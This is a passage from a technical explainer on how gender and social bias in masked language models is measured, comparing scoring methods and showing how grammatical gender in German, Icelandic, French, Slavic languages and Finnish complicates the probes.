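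Kurita and colleagues tested their score on five associations that psychologists had already found in people. For careers and family, they put words such as "he", "she", "men" and "women" into frames like "[person] likes [attribute]" and computed an average bias score for each career word and each family word. The effect size is the gap between the two groups of words, measured in standard deviations. They then shuffled the words between the groups to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 1% level:

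| Association | Word vectors, GloVe | Word vectors, BERT | Corrected probabilities, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Men and careers, women and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Men and maths, women and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Men and science, women and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

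In BERT, associations were significant (marked with asterisks) only with the corrected probabilities. For the association about race, the vector-based test did not reach significance even though its effect size was larger than that of the corrected probabilities.

They also scored job titles from a data set of employee salaries and found that 88.5% were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". The same was true of 84.0% of skills, which they scored with the template "[person] can do [attribute]". They conclude that BERT is strongly skewed toward male pronouns, and in a separate test they link their score to errors in identifying whom a pronoun refers to.

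The 88.5% figure calls for some caution. The correction is supposed to remove the model's general lean, yet more than three quarters of the jobs, skills, positive traits and negative traits still lean male. Attributes of every kind can't all be more male than average, so the prior is probably a poor reference point here. One likely reason is that the frame for jobs and traits reduces to "[MASK] is [MASK]", which the model may complete with phrases that are not about people. The percentage is good evidence that job titles raise "he" more than "she" relative to that sentence, but weaker evidence that BERT has learned a male stereotype for nearly nine in ten jobs.

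### Words that need several tokens

All the formulas so far assume that the person word is a single token. Even in English, this assumption often fails for words other than pronouns. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that BERT splits 8% of the words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American texts, and RoBERTa splits 25%.

Multilingual models have a much smaller vocabulary for each language. If the vocabulary were divided evenly, mBERT would have about 1,100 tokens per language and XLM-R 2,500, compared with 30,000 for English BERT. Related languages share many tokens, so the real gap is smaller, but words such as "sister" or "husband" can easily be split into several tokens in a language with little training text.

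The easiest remedy is to drop words that are missing from the model's vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues did this for BERT in their vector-based tests, then removed more words at random from the larger group to make the two groups equal in size. Dropping words keeps the calculation simple but leaves a sample of common words. If a tokenizer splits feminine forms more often than masculine ones, it also changes which women the probe covers.

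Ahn and Oh keep the split words. They give a word of $k$ tokens $k$ masks and multiply the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$P(\text{word}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i \mid \text{all } k \text{ tokens masked})$$

Multiplying a word's token probabilities together tends to give longer words lower probabilities, because each extra token adds another factor below one. Suppose the male word is one token with a probability of 0.04, and the female word is two tokens with a probability of 0.10 each. The product for the female word is 0.01, so the male word looks four times as likely. StereoSet's score instead averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. Converting that average back from a logarithm gives the female word 0.10, which reverses the result and makes the female word look two and a half times as likely.

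Dividing by a prior should help, because the prior of a split word contains the same number of factors. But Ahn and Oh's results suggest that problems can remain. They measured ethnic bias by putting thirty country names into frames such as "People from [MASK] are [attribute]". Their Categorical Bias score is the variance of the names' association scores, averaged over frames and attributes. Variance works for any number of groups, so it would suit a probe with more than two pronouns. However, it shows only how large the differences are, not which group they favour.

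For mBERT, the score was 0.66 in English and 0.89 in German, but 208 in Chinese and 393 in Korean. A variance of 393 corresponds to a typical difference of about 20 on the natural logarithm scale, or a factor of several hundred million, which is hard to believe as a measure of prejudice. Ahn and Oh point to mBERT's weakness in languages with little training text, but note that Chinese has plenty. Word splitting may also contribute, because BERT's tokenizers divide Chinese into single characters, so most country names take several tokens. The monolingual Chinese model also had the highest score of the six monolingual models, at 65.

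### Scoring the whole sentence

Another approach is to give a score to each full sentence and compare "He is a nurse" with "She is a nurse". A left-to-right model can do this by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. A masked model has no such natural order. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead use the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL. They mask one token at a time, record the log probability of the original token given all the others, and add up the results:

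$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

Here $s_t$ is token number $t$ of the sentence, and $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with that token masked. A sentence of ten tokens requires ten predictions.

The score measures how well the parts of a sentence fit together rather than how common the sentence is. For the phrase "San Francisco", Salazar and colleagues report a log probability of −8.69 from GPT-2, a left-to-right model, and a PLL of −1.01 from RoBERTa. GPT-2's score is much lower because "San" is unlikely as an opening word. RoBERTa predicts "San" with "Francisco" as context, so it gives "San" a probability close to 1.

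In a minimal pair, the difference between the two PLLs combines both ways of masking a probe. One part is the log ratio of "he" to "she" with the job visible, which is $\ln 2$ in the invented nurse example. Another part compares the probability of "nurse" after "he" with its probability after "she". If the model's predictions were consistent, Bayes' rule would make this part equal to the corrected score, $-\ln 3$. The words "is" and "a" are easy to predict in either sentence and add little. The total is then

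$$\ln 2 - \ln 3 \approx -0.41,$$

which leans slightly female, between the uncorrected ratio and the corrected score.

CrowS-Pairs leaves out the words that differ and adds up only the terms for the shared words. With $U$ for the shared tokens and $M$ for the tokens that differ, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, write its score as:

$$\text{CPS}(S) = \sum_{w \in U} \ln P(w \mid U_{\setminus w}, M)$$

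In the nurse example, this method should give a score close to the corrected one without a prior. It also avoids comparing person words with different numbers of tokens, because it scores the same shared tokens in both sentences. But the two sentences must share enough words. Pikuliak and colleagues found the method a poor fit for Slovak, where verbs and adjectives also change form with gender, so the sentences share fewer words.

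For words that do differ, the PLL gives rare words that are split into several tokens scores that are much too high. Kauf and Ivanova use the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". The whole word may be surprising in its sentence, but "so" is easy to predict when the other two tokens are visible. Multiplying probabilities with every token masked tends to make the scores of such words too low, so a rare feminine job title could lower a sentence's score under that method and raise it under the PLL.

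Their remedy is to mask the token being predicted together with any later tokens of the same word. BERT has to predict "so" with the whole word masked, then "##uven" with only "so" visible, and then "##ir" with both earlier pieces visible:

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t} \ln P\left(s_{w,t} \mid S_{\setminus \{s_{w,t'} :\ t' \geq t\}}\right)$$

The index $w$ runs over words and $t$ over the tokens in each word. Kauf and Ivanova also tried masking the whole word at every step, but found that this penalised words split into several tokens too heavily.

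They compared the versions on 782 pairs of simple sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". With the original PLL, sentences with more tokens tended to receive higher probability scores, the reverse of what one would expect. Both corrected versions removed this pattern. The choice of version had a smaller effect on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs that test grammar. BERT base scored the acceptable sentence higher in 84.2% of pairs with the original PLL, 84.7% with later tokens masked, and 83.1% with whole words masked.

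These tests used only English. Kauf and Ivanova warn that their method may not carry over to languages such as Turkish or Finnish, which build long words out of many parts. Sentence scores from mBERT may also be less informative. Salazar and colleagues used PLLs to choose among candidate translations from English into German. Scores from a German BERT raised translation quality from 30.4 to about 31.3 on the BLEU scale, while scores from mBERT left it almost unchanged.

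### Scoring without masks

Kaneko and Bollegala propose a way to score a sentence without masking anything. They object that a masked word often has several good answers, so the probability of any particular one can be low for reasons unrelated to bias. They also object that masking a different token each time keeps changing the context. Their All Unmasked Likelihood, or AUL, gives the model the complete sentence and averages the log probability of each token at its own position:

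$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \ln P(w_i \mid S)$$

A second version, AULA, weights each token by attention, the set of numbers that control how much the model draws on each token when it processes the others:

$$\text{AULA}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \alpha_i \ln P(w_i \mid S)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha_i$ is the average attention weight for token $w_i$. The weights are meant to reduce the influence of words such as articles and prepositions.

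A model's predictions can be informative even for words it can already see. BERT also trained on randomly replaced tokens, so it has learned not to copy its input blindly. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT recovered 82.8% of the visible tokens. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of each sentence, this fell to 69.6%, which suggests that the predictions depend on context. Salazar and colleagues also found that scores without masks are useful, though less so than scores with masks. When they used BERT to choose among candidate speech transcripts, the error rate fell from 7.2% to 4.4% with masks and to 5.8% without them.

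A weakness of AUL is that it relies on small differences between nearly certain predictions. For a pair of sentences about immigrants and Americans, BERT's AULA scores were −0.01 and −0.03. The CrowS-Pairs scores ranked the same sentences in the opposite order, at −33.84 and −31.72.

Zalkikar and Chandra (2024), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, defend masking by arguing that these models are trained to predict masked tokens. They mask each token in turn and measure how far the correct token falls below the model's top choice, in rank or in probability. To test their measures, they trained models further on sentences biased against a known group and checked which measures detected the change. Their measures detected it more accurately than older ones, some of which underestimated the added bias. This is a better test than most bias measures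 get, because the researchers know in which direction the model's bias should have changed. However, the test covers only English models, and the added bias came from the same kind of sentences used for scoring.

### Counting wins or measuring the gap

After scoring every pair, a researcher has to summarise the results. Many studies count how often one sentence beats the other. For $N$ pairs of a stereotypical sentence $S^{\text{st}}$ and an anti-stereotypical sentence $S^{\text{at}}$, and any scoring function $f$, the result is a percentage:

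$$\frac{100}{N} \sum_{(S^{\text{st}},\, S^{\text{at}})} \mathbb{1}\left[f(S^{\text{st}}) > f(S^{\text{at}})\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the stereotypical sentence scores higher and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to average the differences between the scores. This keeps their size, but positive and negative differences can cancel out. Averaging the absolute differences prevents that, at the cost of losing the direction. Three invented models, each with a bias score for four jobs, show how far these summaries can diverge:

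| Model | Scores for four jobs | Jobs leaning male | Average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 2.0, 2.0, −2.0, −2.0 | 50% | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 25% | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Counting makes model A look extremely biased, although it barely distinguishes between the genders. Model B strongly associates some jobs with men and others with women, yet it looks perfectly fair by both the count and the average. Model C leans female by the count and male by the average. Kurita's figure of 88.5% is also based on a count, so it doesn't measure how strongly the typical job leans male.

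Some measures discard the size of the probabilities at an earlier stage. Delobelle and colleagues describe DisCo, which puts male and female names into templates such as "[person] likes to [MASK]", keeps the model's top three words for each, and counts how many differ. The Jensen-Shannon measure instead compares full probability distributions.

Counts also lead people to treat 50% as the score of an unbiased model. Pikuliak and colleagues object that a person who chose the stereotypical sentence half the time would probably be considered biased. If the alternative is a neutral sentence such as "All women are people", a fair model should arguably choose it every time. For a minimal pair such as "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse", 50% makes more sense, but a model can score 50% and still have strong stereotypes, as model B does.

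They also criticise StereoSet for reporting percentages without any statistical test, and the margins of error can be wide. Kaneko and Bollegala scored BERT on 255 pairs about gender from StereoSet. The model preferred the stereotype in 63.1% of pairs with StereoSet's own score and 49.8% with AUL. The 95% margin of error is about six points, so the higher figure is clear evidence of a preference for the stereotypical word, while the lower one is consistent with no preference or a small one in either direction. On the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, BERT scored 57.6% with the original measure and 53.1% with AUL, a difference that could largely be noise.

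### Changing the metric on the same sentences

Delobelle and colleagues concluded from their survey that many bias measures for language models are incompatible with each other. In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this across five languages with much larger samples. They collected sentences with exactly one gendered word from translated TED talks, masked that word, and used a model to predict the most likely male and female words for the gap. Where the model produced a good candidate for only one gender, they took the other from a word list. This produced about 22,600 to 97,000 sentence pairs per language.

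They then scored the pairs in two ways. The Strict Bias Metric compares the two complete sentences using AULA and counts how often the male version wins. The Direct Comparison Bias Metric counts how often the best male word has a higher probability in the gap than the best female word. Above 50, both indicate a lean towards men:

| Language | Strict Bias Metric | Direct Comparison Bias Metric | Male sentences in the talks |
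|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5 | 75.2 | 62.8% |
| Chinese | 53.2 | 89.6 | 63.7% |
| German | 55.4 | 44.7 | 48.9% |
| Portuguese | 61.0 | 73.4 | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 50.7 | 72.3 | 66.3% |

Changing the metric reversed the result for English and German, and with samples this large, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The other three languages kept the same direction, but Spanish went from almost even to strongly male. Yu and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that results "often flip" with the metric, but the phrase does not appear in the abstract of the journal version of *What Is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?* (2024). Two reversals in five languages make it risky to rely on a single metric, though "often" somewhat overstates how frequently the results flipped.

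In every language, the direct comparison shows a bias in the same direction as the talks themselves. Yu and colleagues infer that it partly measures the content of the corpus, since a sentence from a talk about a man may still indicate a man after the gendered word is masked. Like the female share, the metric also does not correct for a general preference for male words. German may differ from the other languages partly because of its word list. Yu and colleagues removed the pronoun "sie" and its male counterpart because "sie" can also mean "you", so German has few of the common pronouns that dominate in the other languages.

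Two studies can use the same metric name for different calculations. Yu and colleagues print a formula for AULA that masks each token while the model predicts it, which amounts to a weighted PLL. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (2023) uses Kaneko and Bollegala's original version, in which the model receives the full, unmasked sentence.

Yu and colleagues recommend large data sets and several metrics. They also kept the Strict Bias Metric but changed the sentences, swapping gendered words using a fixed list instead of letting the model choose the replacements. This reversed the direction of the measured bias for English, Chinese and Spanish. They ran all these tests on a separate monolingual BERT model for each language and did not test mBERT or XLM-R.

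## Languages whose grammar reveals the person's gender

An English job title such as "electrician" fits "he" and "she" equally well. If a model prefers one of them in "[MASK] is an electrician", grammar cannot be the reason. German has two forms of the title: a man is an "Elektriker" and a woman is an "Elektrikerin". When Bartl and colleagues translated BEC-Pro, they gave each person word the matching form, as correct German requires. In a simple case, the probes look like this:

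| Full sentence | Person word masked |
|---|---|
| Er ist Elektriker. (He is an electrician.) | [MASK] ist Elektriker. |
| Sie ist Elektrikerin. (She is an electrician.) | [MASK] ist Elektrikerin. |

In the second probe, the ending "-in" shows that the person is a woman. A model that has learned German grammar will raise the probability of "sie" (she) whether the person is a nurse, a roofer or a judge. The score then mostly measures agreement, the rule that related words in a sentence must match in gender, rather than what the model associates with the job.

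In English, the bias score compares "he" and "she" in the same sentence. In German, the two association scores come from different sentences:

$$A_{\text{female}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{sie} \mid \text{Elektrikerin})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{sie})}, \qquad A_{\text{male}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{er} \mid \text{Elektriker})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{er})}$$

If a model follows agreement perfectly and considers only "er" and "sie" for the gap, both numerators are 1 for every job, and the scores depend only on the priors. With invented priors of 0.25 for "sie" and 0.75 for "er", the female score is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$ and the male score is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.29$, whether the job is nurse or roofer. The female score is higher only because "sie" has a lower prior.

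### The German scores

The real results look much like this. Each figure below is an average over 900 sentences:

| Occupations | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Even split | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

In English, the male score minus the female score rises from −1.18 for women's jobs to 0.99 for men's jobs, a difference of 2.17. In German, it is −0.71, −0.78 and −0.68 for the three job groups, a range of only 0.10. Including the job title in a German sentence makes a female word about eight times as likely and a male word about four times as likely, almost regardless of the job.

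The small remaining differences are not evidence of stereotypes either. Female words score slightly lower with women's jobs than with men's, the opposite of what a stereotype would produce. Scores also vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so chance could easily explain a difference of 0.09.

The gap between female and male words is highly significant in all three groups of jobs, so someone who tested only the male-dominated jobs could wrongly conclude that German BERT strongly associates roofers and plumbers with women. Comparing male-dominated with female-dominated jobs reveals this error.

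A flat pattern alone doesn't prove that the probe has failed, because a model with no stereotypes would also produce one. But a lack of stereotypes wouldn't explain why both male and female words become several times more likely whenever a job title appears. Grammatical agreement easily explains this, because each person word appears with a title that matches its gender. The German scores are therefore no evidence that the model is fair, since this probe would hardly detect stereotypes even if the model had the same ones as English BERT.

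Bartl and colleagues attribute the higher female scores to markedness. In German, the masculine title is the basic form, and most feminine titles add "-in" to it. The feminine form almost always refers to a woman, while people also use the masculine form for mixed groups or for someone whose gender they don't know. So "Elektrikerin" is a stronger clue to "sie" than "Elektriker" is to "er".

They also note that feminine titles can be rare, which may raise the female score by lowering the prior. When the job is masked too, the model's prediction depends on every word that could fill the gap, and masculine titles are more common in its training text. Female person words therefore start with a low probability, and showing a feminine title raises it by a large amount.

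Agreement may not explain the whole increase. Eight of BEC-Pro's nine pairs of person words include "my" or "this", which also change with gender in German, as in "mein Sohn" (my son) and "meine Tochter" (my daughter). "Meine" stays visible even in the version that provides the prior, so the model can already predict a feminine noun, but "Meine [MASK] ist [MASK]" could just as well begin a sentence about an opinion or a flat. A job title shows that the noun refers to a person, which, like agreement, would make both "Tochter" and "Sohn" more likely in their own sentences regardless of stereotypes.

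### Does the leak affect mBERT and XLM-R?

Bartl and colleagues used only monolingual models, but mBERT and XLM-R probably have the same problem. Both learned to predict missing words in German text, where matching word endings are among the most reliable clues.

*GRUFF* (2026) provides some direct evidence from German by testing whether models, including XLM-R, use the right pronoun for a person. Overall, performance was similar for "er" and "sie", probably because the gender of the noun gives the model an additional, repeated clue to the pronoun. *GRUFF* concludes that German pronoun use shows less bias than English because German marks gender more often. This helps people who need correct pronouns, but the clue in the noun can hide stereotypes from someone trying to measure them.

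Leakage also makes models harder to compare. A model that has learned German grammar poorly will rely less on the ending "-in", so its scores may be lower and vary more with the job. If mBERT and XLM-R scored differently on German BEC-Pro, the difference could reflect how well each had learned gender agreement.

### Attributes with one form for both genders

The simplest fix is to use only attributes that have the same form for men and women. Character traits work in German because adjectives don't change after "ist", as in "er ist ehrlich" (he is honest) and "sie ist ehrlich" (she is honest). Most adjectives in French and Slovak do change in this position, so this doesn't work for them. Some job titles also have a single form, such as "journaliste" in French and "periodista" in Spanish (both "journalist").

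Excluding job titles that reveal gender leaves a shorter and less representative list. A researcher who wants 20 jobs done mostly by women and 20 done mostly by men has to choose from the jobs that remain, which may not include the ones with the strongest stereotypes.

Neutral nouns can enlarge the list, but they still have a grammatical gender. A German "Lehrkraft" (member of teaching staff) can be a man or a woman, but the noun is always feminine. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by asking eight generative models to write about an invented person. The prompts contained no stereotypes and used either "die Person" (the person), which is feminine, or "der Mensch" (the human being), which is masculine. The person's gender matched the noun's in 53% to 80% of the texts, depending on the model. The lowest figure came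 from Claude 3 Haiku, which described a woman 93% of the time, so the person's gender could vary little with the noun. The test used only six prompts and no masked models, but it suggests that a noun with a neutral meaning can still influence the result.

### Masculine titles for everyone

Icelandic job titles seem to provide this repair already. *Gendered Grammar or Ingrained Bias?* (Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson, 2024) uses 394 job titles in its probe, of which 381 are grammatically masculine, 8 feminine and 5 neuter. Most of the masculine titles apply to anyone in the job. A woman who teaches is a "kennari", a masculine noun, and even an adjective describing her as a teacher agrees with the noun's gender rather than hers: "hún er góður kennari" (she is a good teacher) uses the masculine form of "good". The title therefore doesn't rule out "hún" (she) the way "Elektriker" rules out "sie".

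Icelandic uses masculine job titles for women partly because feminists of the 1960s and 1970s generally wanted women to take over existing titles instead of creating separate ones. When the old word for nurse, "hjúkrunarkona" (nursing woman), became outdated, its replacement was the masculine "hjúkrunarfræðingur" (nursing specialist). More recently, critics have argued that using masculine forms for everyone makes women and non-binary people invisible.

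Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson had five models fill the gap in "[MASK] is a [occupation]" and calculated the female share from the probabilities of "hún" (she) and "hann" (he). The average over all jobs was about 0.31 in four models and about 0.22 in the fifth, a multilingual model that its developers had trained further on Icelandic. The fifth model's margin of error did not overlap with those of the others.

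Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson suspect that the masculine job titles are the main cause of this lean. It may also arise because "hann" is more common than "hún" in the models' training data. In the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, which three of the five models were trained on, 29% of singular pronouns are masculine, 14.5% are feminine and the rest are neuter. Without the neuter forms, a third are feminine, close to the 0.31 in the probe. Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson did not correct for the prior, so their scores cannot separate the effect of the titles from the general frequency of the pronouns.

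Researchers also disagree about whether such a general lean is bias. Delobelle and colleagues describe earlier work on RobBERT, a Dutch model, that counted a general preference for male pronouns as bias but not a link between pronouns and jobs, because such links are normal in a language with grammatical gender. Kurita and colleagues took the opposite view, and their log probability bias score removes the general preference. Measuring only this preference avoids the problem of grammatical agreement, but it provides no information about particular jobs.

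The Icelandic titles for nurse, professor and kindergarten teacher are all masculine, so grammatical gender cannot explain why the models' pronoun preferences differ between these jobs. All five models favoured "hún" (she) for nurses, with shares of 68% to 92%. Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson assume that more than 90% of Icelandic nurses are women, so the models do not seem to exaggerate the real share. For "prófessor", every model gave "hann" (he) at least 80%, while for kindergarten teachers most gave "hún" at least as large a share as "hann".

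For feminine titles, the effects of grammar and society are harder to separate. All the models favoured "hún" (she) for "ljósmóðir" (midwife), whose last part means "mother", and for "flugfreyja" (female flight attendant). Among titles ending in "-maður" (man), those for firefighters and rescue workers leaned male, but one model gave "alþingismaður" (member of parliament) a 64% chance of being female. The model with multilingual origins favoured "hann" (he) for all 43 titles ending in "-stjóri" (boss), whereas ScandiBERT, trained on several Nordic languages, favoured "hún" for 25 of them.

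Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson also placed a sentence naming a person, such as "This is [name]", before the probe, using ten traditionally male and ten traditionally female names. A model that relied fully on the name would always choose the matching pronoun. ScandiBERT came close for male names, but two of the models changed their predictions much less. A strongly gendered job title could still lead a model to choose a pronoun that didn't match the name.

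The model with the lowest female share (0.22) also had the highest linear correlation with the real share of women across job categories (0.52, against 0.40 to 0.50 for the others). A model can therefore lean strongly male overall and still rank jobs fairly realistically. For a probe in a language with generic masculine titles, the ranking can be more useful than the average, because the average also reflects how common each pronoun is.

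### Rewriting the sentence in French

Grammatical agreement causes a different problem for pairs of full sentences. CrowS-Pairs scores just the words that both sentences share, so the two sentences should differ only in the group they describe. In French, "Women talk a lot" could become "Les femmes sont bavardes", but the version about men is "Les hommes sont bavards". Because the adjective changes along with the noun, the sentences share only "les" and "sont", and the method would not score the word that expresses the stereotype.

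In *French CrowS-Pairs*, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) solved this by paraphrasing. They used "parlent à tort et à travers", which has the same form after "les femmes" and "les hommes", so all the words about talking count towards the score. Many sentences, such as "Les femmes ne savent pas conduire" (women can't drive), need no such change because they work equally well with "hommes". Gamboa and colleagues list paraphrasing as a way to adapt tests to languages that mark gender heavily.

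A paraphrase can change the meaning, however. The French expression is closer to "talk without thinking" than to "talk a lot", so the new sentence is more insulting than the original. A difference between the French and English scores for that pair could therefore come from the models, the sentences or both. Paraphrasing also takes skilled work. Névéol and colleagues tried editing machine translations, but the translators preferred to start from scratch. Even then, some pairs could not meet the requirement. The sentences in one English pair differ only in using "dyslexia" or "handwriting", but the French needs "sa dyslexie" and "son écriture", so two words change.

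The finished set has 1,677 pairs, of which 1,467 are translations and 210 are new French examples. On the gender pairs, mBERT rated the more stereotypical sentence as more likely 48.0% of the time in French and 46.2% in English. The margin of error for 321 pairs is about 5.5 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. The three French monolingual models scored between 47.7% and 54.8%, also within that margin of 50%, while English BERT and RoBERTa both scored 58.4%.

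The weaker French results could mean that the French models have fewer gender stereotypes, or that the translated sentences express American stereotypes that are weaker in France. Paraphrasing is unlikely to be the main reason for mBERT's low score, because mBERT showed no preference for stereotypes in the English sentences either. Névéol and colleagues did not test XLM-R.

### Predicting the gendered ending

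Grammatical gender can also be useful, because a researcher can mask the gendered word and check whether the model expects a masculine or a feminine form. Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues built the GEST data set on this idea in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023). "I am emotional" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but in Slovak a man says "Som emotívny" and a woman says "Som emotívna". The researcher gives the model "Som [MASK]" and compares the probabilities of the two adjectives. "Som" (I am) is the same for men and women, so the visible text doesn't reveal the speaker's gender.

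Pikuliak and colleagues collected stereotypes from a workshop with five gender experts and a review of the literature, then reduced them to 16 broad claims. Seven are about women, such as that they are beautiful or neat, and nine are about men, such as that they are leaders or strong. Five professional translators wrote English sentences to match the claims. The team removed unsuitable sentences and the few that were not in the first person, which left 3,565.

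They next needed masculine and feminine versions in nine Slavic languages, so they put "He said" or "She said" before each sentence and machine-translated it. They kept a pair only if the two translations differed in exactly one word and both forms of that word began with the same letter. This rule removes pairs in which the translation system chose a different word. In a manual check, 79 of 80 accepted pairs were correct, and none of 80 rejected pairs should have been kept.

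For each stereotype $i$, the masculine rate $q_i$ is the geometric mean of the probability of the masculine form divided by that of the feminine form. Pikuliak and colleagues then combine the rates for the stereotypes about men into $q_m$ and those for the stereotypes about women into $q_f$, and divide one by the other:

$$g_s = \frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

A stereotype rate $g_s$ above 1 means that the model favours masculine forms more in sentences that fit stereotypes about men. A general preference for masculine forms does not affect $g_s$. If a model made every masculine form twice as likely relative to the feminine one, $q_m$ and $q_f$ would both double, and the two changes would cancel out.

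Pikuliak and colleagues tested mBERT, XLM-R base and large, and two related models, XLM-R XL and XLM-V. Most had stereotype rates above 1.2, with fairly consistent results across languages. XLM-R and its relatives generally had higher rates in the Slavic languages than in English, although the English test used a different design, in which the model chose between words such as "he" and "she" as the speaker. These are some of the masculine rates for XLM-R large:

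| Stereotype | Slovak | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Women are beautiful | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Women are neat and diligent | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Women are social | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| Men are sexual | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Men are professional | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| Men are leaders | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Men are strong | 1.70 | 1.34 |

In Slovak, the model gives the masculine form 0.4 times the probability of the feminine form in sentences about beauty, but 1.6 times in sentences about leadership. Combining all 16 rates gives a stereotype rate of about 1.66 for Slovak and 1.37 for Polish. Sentences about sex are an exception to the stereotypical pattern. Pikuliak and colleagues saw the same exception in machine translation and suspect that the models have learned to sexualise women more than they have learned the stereotype about men.

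mBERT had lower stereotype rates, and some fell below 1. In Polish it made masculine forms about 4.1 times as likely in sentences about being social, a stereotype about women, but only 3.0 times as likely in sentences about being strong. Its general preference for masculine forms was large, but it did not follow the stereotypes. Pikuliak and colleagues point to its training on Wikipedia and suggest that careful selection of training text can reduce stereotypes. But mBERT may also be too weak in these languages to connect the topic of a sentence with the gender of the speaker. Its low English rate supports the Wikipedia explanation, although it does not rule out a general weakness in the model.

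GEST avoids the agreement problem in BEC-Pro, but it can only use pairs that differ in a single token. This reduced the average number of pairs per language from 2,966 to between 1,787 and 1,894, depending on the model. Each model splits words differently, so the models were not all tested on the same pairs. The design also requires a language that marks the speaker's gender. Russian does so in "I cried" but not in "I like", so some of the Slovak examples have no gendered equivalent in Russian. *EuroGEST* (2025) later extended the data set to 30 European languages.

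GEST is also a poor fit for occupations, because a woman may use a masculine title for herself. In Slovak, for example, some women scientists call themselves "vedec" (masculine) rather than "vedkyňa" (feminine). A model that prefers "vedec" may have learned this usage rather than an association between scientists and men. Without job titles, researchers have no direct way to compare GEST scores with workforce statistics.

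The models may also respond to individual words more than to the meaning of a sentence. Pikuliak and colleagues looked at 166 sentences that express stereotypes about men but contain family-related words such as "children" or "partner". Across the multilingual models, the average masculine rate for these sentences was 1.27, close to the 1.20 for stereotypes about women and well below the 1.47 for stereotypes about men. A sentence about providing for one's children may therefore shift a model toward feminine forms simply because it mentions children.

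### Judging the completions in Czech, Slovak and Polish

Another option is to leave the person unmasked and have the model complete the sentence, as Martinková and colleagues did with their Czech, Slovak and Polish templates. Grammatical gender agreement still affects the completions. For "Moje dcera je" (my daughter is), the Czech model's completions included the feminine words "učitelka" (teacher) and "zpěvačka" (singer). For "Můj syn je" (my son is), they included the masculine words for "hero", "police officer" and "murderer". Counting how many completions differ between men and women would show a large difference even if the model predicted the same jobs for both, because the word endings would differ.

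Martinková and colleagues instead compared the meanings of the completions by counting how many appeared in HurtLex, the list of hurtful words. The table gives the share of hurtful words among the top 20 completions for the templates translated from Danish:

| Monolingual model | Male subjects | Female subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Czech | 11.8% | 9.3% |
| Polish | 10.2% | 10.3% |

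The Slovak and Czech models produced more hurtful words about men than about women, often because the completions concerned violence, death or illness, as with "murderer". Martinková and colleagues conclude that the Polish model produces more hurtful words about women, but the evidence for this is weaker. On their handwritten templates, 5.2% of its top five completions for women were hurtful, compared with 1.9% for men. Among the top 20 completions, the figures were 4.6% and 4.2%. They found no substantial gender differences in how positive, intense or dominant the completions were.

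Scoring completions by their meaning removes the most obvious effect of grammatical agreement, but a word list can reintroduce it. If HurtLex contains the masculine form of an insult but not the feminine one, the insult counts only when the subject is a man. Martinková and colleagues did not report a test for this, but when they checked the Slovak HurtLex against a dictionary database, reducing each word to its basic form raised the share of recognised words from 29% to 36%. Some of the apparent harshness towards men could therefore come from missing feminine forms. Reducing the completions and the word list to a common form would help to test this, because a masculine insult and its feminine counterpart would then count as the same insult.

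## Languages without gendered pronouns

The usual probe, which compares the probabilities of gendered pronouns, doesn't work in Finnish because "hän" means both "he" and "she". A researcher can measure the probability of "hän" in "[MASK] on sairaanhoitaja" ("[MASK] is a nurse"), but Finnish has no second pronoun to compare it with. Sentence pairs have the same problem. Gamboa and colleagues point out that "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become "Hän oli arka". Because the two versions are identical, every model gives them the same score.

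Finnish has no grammatical gender either, so adjectives and verbs don't show a person's gender. *Translate With Care* (2025) calls such languages genderless and lists Turkish, Persian and Indonesian as other examples. These languages still have words for "woman" and "mother", and many of their first names suggest a gender. Some researchers drop sentences that lose their gender in translation, while others use such words to restore it. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, notes that most low-resource and genderless languages lack a dedicated benchmark for gender bias.

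### Nouns, relatives and names

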